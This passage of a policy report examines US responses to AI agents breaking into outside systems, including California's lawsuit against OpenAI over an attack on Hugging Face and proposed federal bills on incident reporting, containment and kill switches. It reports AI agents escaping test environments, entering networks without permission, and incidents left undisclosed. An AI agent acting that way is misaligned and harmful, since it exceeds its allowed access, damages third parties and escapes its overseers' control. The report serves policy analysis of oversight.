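| State negligence and product liability law | Victims | Carelessness or a defective product, and resulting harm | Victims may not know, or may not want to sue |
| California business practices and nuisance law | State attorney general, among others | An unfair, unlawful or deceptive practice, or a danger to the public | A state court may take years |

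Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It is asking the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to Liu.

### California's lawsuit

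On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing powerful models without adequate safeguards. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). California does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face, so the case avoids the main problem with the federal hacking law.

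According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If these figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had kept about two thirds of them private. Outsiders would need a list of the incidents to judge whether many were minor, as the company could argue.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $3.5 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order, which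 could matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He has a point about the other developers, since a lawsuit against OpenAI does not directly bind Anthropic, Google or Meta. It may also make all of them more reluctant to disclose incidents that no law requires them to report.

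### Reasonable care or mandatory rules

Two House Oversight subcommittees jointly held the 2 December hearing (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours light regulation, told them that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the goals and supervised the agents. According to Johnson, he said the law can require these people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they don't.

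Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, wants the commission to use its existing powers to investigate AI developers' security. If those powers prove too weak, he would consider a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks. Eric Burlison, who also preferred to start with existing law, warned that a regulation that takes two or three years to write could be out of date before it takes effect. CISA's reporting rule, which Congress asked for in 2022, is an example of how slow rulemaking can be.

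Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that rules should require developers to test their strongest models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to check the safeguards. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies cannot blame a model's strength if they leave gaps in their own security.

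Chilson is right that people made the decisions that let these agents escape, and a duty of care could apply to an internal test as easily as to a product. Plummer's proposed pre-release tests would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. But a court or the Federal Trade Commission can enforce reasonable care only after someone learns of an incident. OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki and RubyGems incidents until researchers found them, and two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing.

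A narrow reporting duty would therefore make Chilson's approach work better. It could require developers to tell CISA and the victim within a few days whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, however small the damage. Many reports would cover harmless incidents, so the first report on each incident should be short. Congress would also have to decide whether a company's report could be used against it in court, because a developer that fears a lawsuit may look less carefully for incidents.

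CISA would be the natural agency to receive the reports, which puts the matter within the authority of Ogles's subcommittee. The subcommittee could start by asking CISA when it will finish the rule Congress ordered in 2022.

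## What the bills before Congress would change

Requiring reports of break-ins by AI agents would take a new law, and members of Congress have proposed several bills that go well beyond reporting. The FRONTIER Act would set safety duties for the developers of the most powerful models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a model down. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline. Congress has passed none of them, and the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

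### The main proposals

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | SAFE AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte (R-California), Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) | Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) | Ted Lieu (D-California), Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) |
| Status | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Outline released 19 November 2026 | Announced 23 July 2026 |
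| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Frontier models; sponsors' announcement gives no cut-off | Those above a computing threshold, from companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from them |
| Testing duty | Developers assess their own models; licensed outsiders check the largest developers | Outside check of developers' work | Mainly a duty to keep a working means of slowing or stopping the model |
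| Enforcing agency | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Not announced | Department of Homeland Security |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Civil penalties, amount not announced | Up to $2 million a day for having no switch; $20 million for defying an order |
| State law | Overrides state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports | States may set stricter rules | Unclear |
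| House committee | Energy and Commerce; Science | None yet | Probably Homeland Security |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, two from each party. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes what the Kill Switch Act would cover, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes its penalties. This report infers the bill's likely committee from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

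Andrew Garbarino sponsors none of the three bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), a September survey of the main proposals, includes no framework bill from him. It describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which the Energy Department would test advanced models, and another that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was still writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

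### What the FRONTIER Act asks of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would give larger developers more duties. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The report would have to include the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can qualify.

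A company would also have to publish its safety procedures, and follow them, if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in revenue over three years. An outside auditor would check each year whether it had done so. If a company has spent at least $10 billion on AI and earned more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, a second outside body, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the procedures were good enough and report at least every six months.

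These reviews would cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting a reviewer's advice, though the Commerce Department could add one through its rules on corrective action. The developer would choose and pay the reviewer. To limit this conflict of interest, reviewers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and GAO would report on that independence every year.

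Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. One of these is "loss of control" of a model, which should cover the July break-in, although the bill does not define the term. If OpenAI recognised its own agents from Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, the bill would have required it to report to the government by 19 July, two days before it told the public.

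The report would be confidential. The bill doesn't require the developer to tell the victim, and the Commerce Department would not have to tell CISA, so a hospital whose network an agent had entered might hear nothing. The 72-hour period begins only when the developer learns of the incident, so the rule would do little about a developer that fails to notice it.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill as introduced requires developers to protect their models' weights from theft but has no specific rule for keeping an agent inside a test environment.

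A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years spends about $9 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be painful for such a developer, though it could accept the fines for a short violation as a business expense. A fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would exceed its daily spending on AI, and anyone who wilfully defied the order could face up to ten years in prison.

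### Two ways to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even before it caused harm. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. A first order could last up to 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to put the facts and reasons in writing and issue a second order. That order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

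This procedure would have addressed several of Anthropic's complaints about the June restriction on Fable 5. The government would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify the order at a hearing. Congress would have received a copy within three days. But unless Anthropic raised a constitutional claim, it would have had to wait for a second order before going to court, and the restriction lasted only 18 days.

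Commerce might also have struggled to meet the bill's standard of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, because the flaws in Amazon's report were minor. The bill makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, could probably still use export controls. Congress would have to prevent that if it wanted the procedure to govern cases like Fable's.

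The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold but applies to incidents that have already happened. The Department of Homeland Security could act after a loss of control, or after a model's unintended conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The homeland security secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).

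A switch would be most useful against an agent that keeps causing harm after someone has identified it. In July, the department would not have known which company to give the order to until after Hugging Face stopped the attack. A switch also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The two bills conflict as written, because the FRONTIER Act would block any other law from authorising a restriction on the same grounds unless that law expressly mentioned the FRONTIER procedure. The choice between them also affects which committees would oversee the power. The commerce secretary would send emergency orders to the commerce and judiciary committees, while Garbarino's committee would have jurisdiction over an order from the Department of Homeland Security. Trahan prefers Commerce because its work would be visible to the public rather than "buried inside the national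 security apparatus", according to Roll Call.

### Should review before release be mandatory?

At a hearing on 4 June, Seth Magaziner argued for government vetting on the grounds that public safety should not depend on a developer's goodwill. No law would have stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos Preview to the highest bidder, or a competitor from doing the same with a similar model. Delia Ramirez said at the same hearing that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, under rules with "real consequences" instead of voluntary pledges, according to Hendrix's transcript.

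A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies made a similar case to Senate leaders on 16 September. In a letter published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". It wanted the government to set binding standards and independent auditors to check compliance. The break-ins that OpenAI had not disclosed support its case.

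Jack Cable disagreed at the June hearing. He argued to the subcommittee that "restricting access only sets us back" because American businesses need strong models to find and fix their own flaws. He also thought open-weight models were close behind, so a review would delay defenders while attackers would soon have a free alternative that no American reviewer could block.

Both parts of Cable's argument have weaknesses. According to AISI's figures, open models are further behind than he thought, so a month's review would still leave defenders time to use a model before attackers had an equally capable one. Cable also told Andy Ogles that much of security is "low hanging fruit" that doesn't require a frontier model. If he is right, a rural hospital would lose little by waiting a month. The delay would mainly hurt software makers, but a reviewer could let them use the model during the test.

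A better objection to Magaziner is that mandatory review would instead make safety depend on CAISI, which has little money. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a plan for mandatory CAISI tests in which the evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. It concludes that such a rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed office could delay a harmless model for months.

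Supporters of mandatory review can point out that officials already restrict releases without it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A law with published criteria could protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, in addition to protecting the public.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to assess their own models, but it would not provide the government vetting Magaziner wanted, because nobody in government would have to test or approve a model before release. The SAFE AI Act may come closer. Maloy said developers should show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check it (Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It is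 unclear from her statement whether those outsiders would have to finish before release.

The best compromise would require a government test of a model's hacking abilities, with a short deadline, and would send the results to CISA so it could warn infrastructure owners. To stop a release, officials would need a separate order with written reasons. Cable's argument is a strong objection to long delays but a weak one to a test that takes a few weeks.

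### Can a law keep up with the models?

The FRONTIER Act's timetable partly supports Eric Burlison's objection that a rule needing two or three years will be out of date when it takes effect. If the president signed the act on 1 March 2027, the main Commerce rules would be due on 28 August. Developers would not have to publish their safety procedures until 1 March 2028. The largest developers would have to hire a reviewer within a year of Commerce licensing the first one, so they could wait until late August 2028 even if Commerce granted that licence on the day its rules were due. By then, at AISI's February growth rate, the hacking tasks that models can complete would be about 14 times as long as on the day of the signing.

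A common proposal is to let an agency update the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise them but not lower them. That is reasonable if training gets cheaper and harmless models start to exceed the thresholds, but the under secretary could not lower them if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. For example, a company that distils a stronger model might stay below 10²⁶ calculations, because the bill counts the computing for the company's own training run and does not mention the computing used to train the model it copied.

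Letting an appointed official lower the threshold would solve this, but the official could then bring a start-up under federal rules without a vote in Congress. Developers would also be less sure which rules would apply to a model they had already begun to train. The bill reduces that uncertainty by delaying any change for at least 180 days. Congress could keep the delay and also give itself time to overturn the change by vote, though this would normally need the president's signature as well.

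Legislators can also regulate procedures instead of test scores. Requirements to assess a model, restrict access to its weights and investigate incidents should stay useful longer than any benchmark. The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on this method, which makes its standard less clear. Its reviewers must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two careful reviewers could disagree about the same model, because they have to weigh benefits such as better medical research against a small chance of a disastrous cyberattack. A developer could also follow good procedures and still release a dangerous model.

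Expiry dates force Congress to reconsider a law. The bill uses them for emergency orders, where they work well because the secretary must justify each renewal with current facts. They are riskier for permanent duties because a safety law could lapse during a government shutdown, as the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information did. A developer that disliked the law would also have an incentive to lobby Congress to delay renewing it.

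Regular reports shift the least power, since they leave each decision with whoever makes it now. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a report on emergency orders twice a year and a report on safety incidents every year from January 2028. But the incident report would combine the companies' figures and omit their names. A member of Congress could learn, for example, that developers had lost control of their models 40 times, but not whether one company was responsible for 35 of those incidents. The Homeland Security Committee would not receive the reports on emergency orders.

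Burlison's objection holds for any rule built around a particular test score, but it is much weaker against a duty to report that an agent has broken into someone's network, because that duty makes sense however skilled the agent is. Congress still has to write such a duty carefully, or it could wait years for a rule, as it has for CISA's. The FRONTIER Act does better by putting the 72-hour deadline in the law itself, but developers would send their reports through a system that Commerce has 180 days to build. Congress could avoid another long wait by having developers report to an existing CISA address until the system is ready.

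### The argument over state laws

California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois passed the first one to require outside safety audits in 2026, according to a press release from Senator Wiener, who wrote California's law. All three laws cover transparency, safety procedures and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override them in those same areas. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the act's targets.

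Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". The federal rules would also be stricter than California's in places. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The state limits fines to $1 million per violation, while the federal bill allows that amount for each day a violation continues. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on general business-practice and public nuisance laws, which the bill does not affect.

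Critics worry more about what states would be barred from doing later. The June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought overriding state law would make it do more harm than good. The override in the July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. If Commerce wrote weak rules, or none, states could not substitute their own.

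The bill's timetable could leave some months in which neither the states nor the federal government can enforce a rule on the subject. Its override of state laws has no delayed start, so it would apparently take effect when the president signed the bill, while developers would have up to a year to publish safety procedures under federal law. A court might narrow the gap, because the bill blocks state laws that impose "new" obligations and a state could argue that its existing duties are not new. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement applies.

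Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections. Developers might then have to follow a federal rule and several state versions of it, which is the patchwork Obernolte wants to prevent. The extra paperwork seems a smaller danger than a weak national rule that no state can improve, since it would fall on a handful of companies that each spend billions of dollars. If Congress does override state laws, an expiry date like the one in the June draft would at least make it return to the question.

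### Why the bills have stalled

On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked House leaders to take up AI bills urgently, calling the summer's incidents "warning shots" (Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). Sponsors of all three proposals in the table joined the request, though they disagree about state laws and which agency should be responsible. The members said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported the next day that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

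Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana largely decides which bills reach the floor, and he saw no hurry. AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", he told reporters on 15 September. The president had called fears about AI a "hoax" the day before, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican members had little reason to force a vote on a bill their own president might veto. The White House may have another reason to resist the FRONTIER Act, which would limit its freedom to restrict models by other means.

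Several committees also share jurisdiction over these bills. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and to Science, and LegiScan showed no further action by early September. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote that month. A single law that combined Commerce's audits, a shutdown power for Homeland Security and changes to export controls would involve at least four committees, and any of their chairs could delay it. Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were working with the responsible committees before finishing the bill's text, which may save time later.

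The likely supporters disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. Many Republicans want one national standard, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Ramirez told the June hearing that Congress "must not undermine state laws" until it has good rules of its own, and praised the Illinois bill. Yet Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. Democrats will therefore have to settle the disagreement among themselves when they take over the House.

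### What lapses on 3 January

Any bill that has not become law by the end of the 119th Congress lapses, even if a committee or one chamber has approved it. That includes the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act, the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill, Hawley's liability bill with Chris Murphy and the Science Committee's bill to establish CAISI in law. The ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, the PILLAR Act and the CISA workforce bill would also lapse. Lieu has argued for passing his bill this year (Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*), but only four weeks remain.

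Nobody has introduced the SAFE AI Act, so it cannot lapse. Its sponsors can use the winter to finish the text and present it to the new committees. Obernolte, Trahan and the others can reintroduce their old bills in January, even unchanged, but each bill will get a new number and need a new committee vote.
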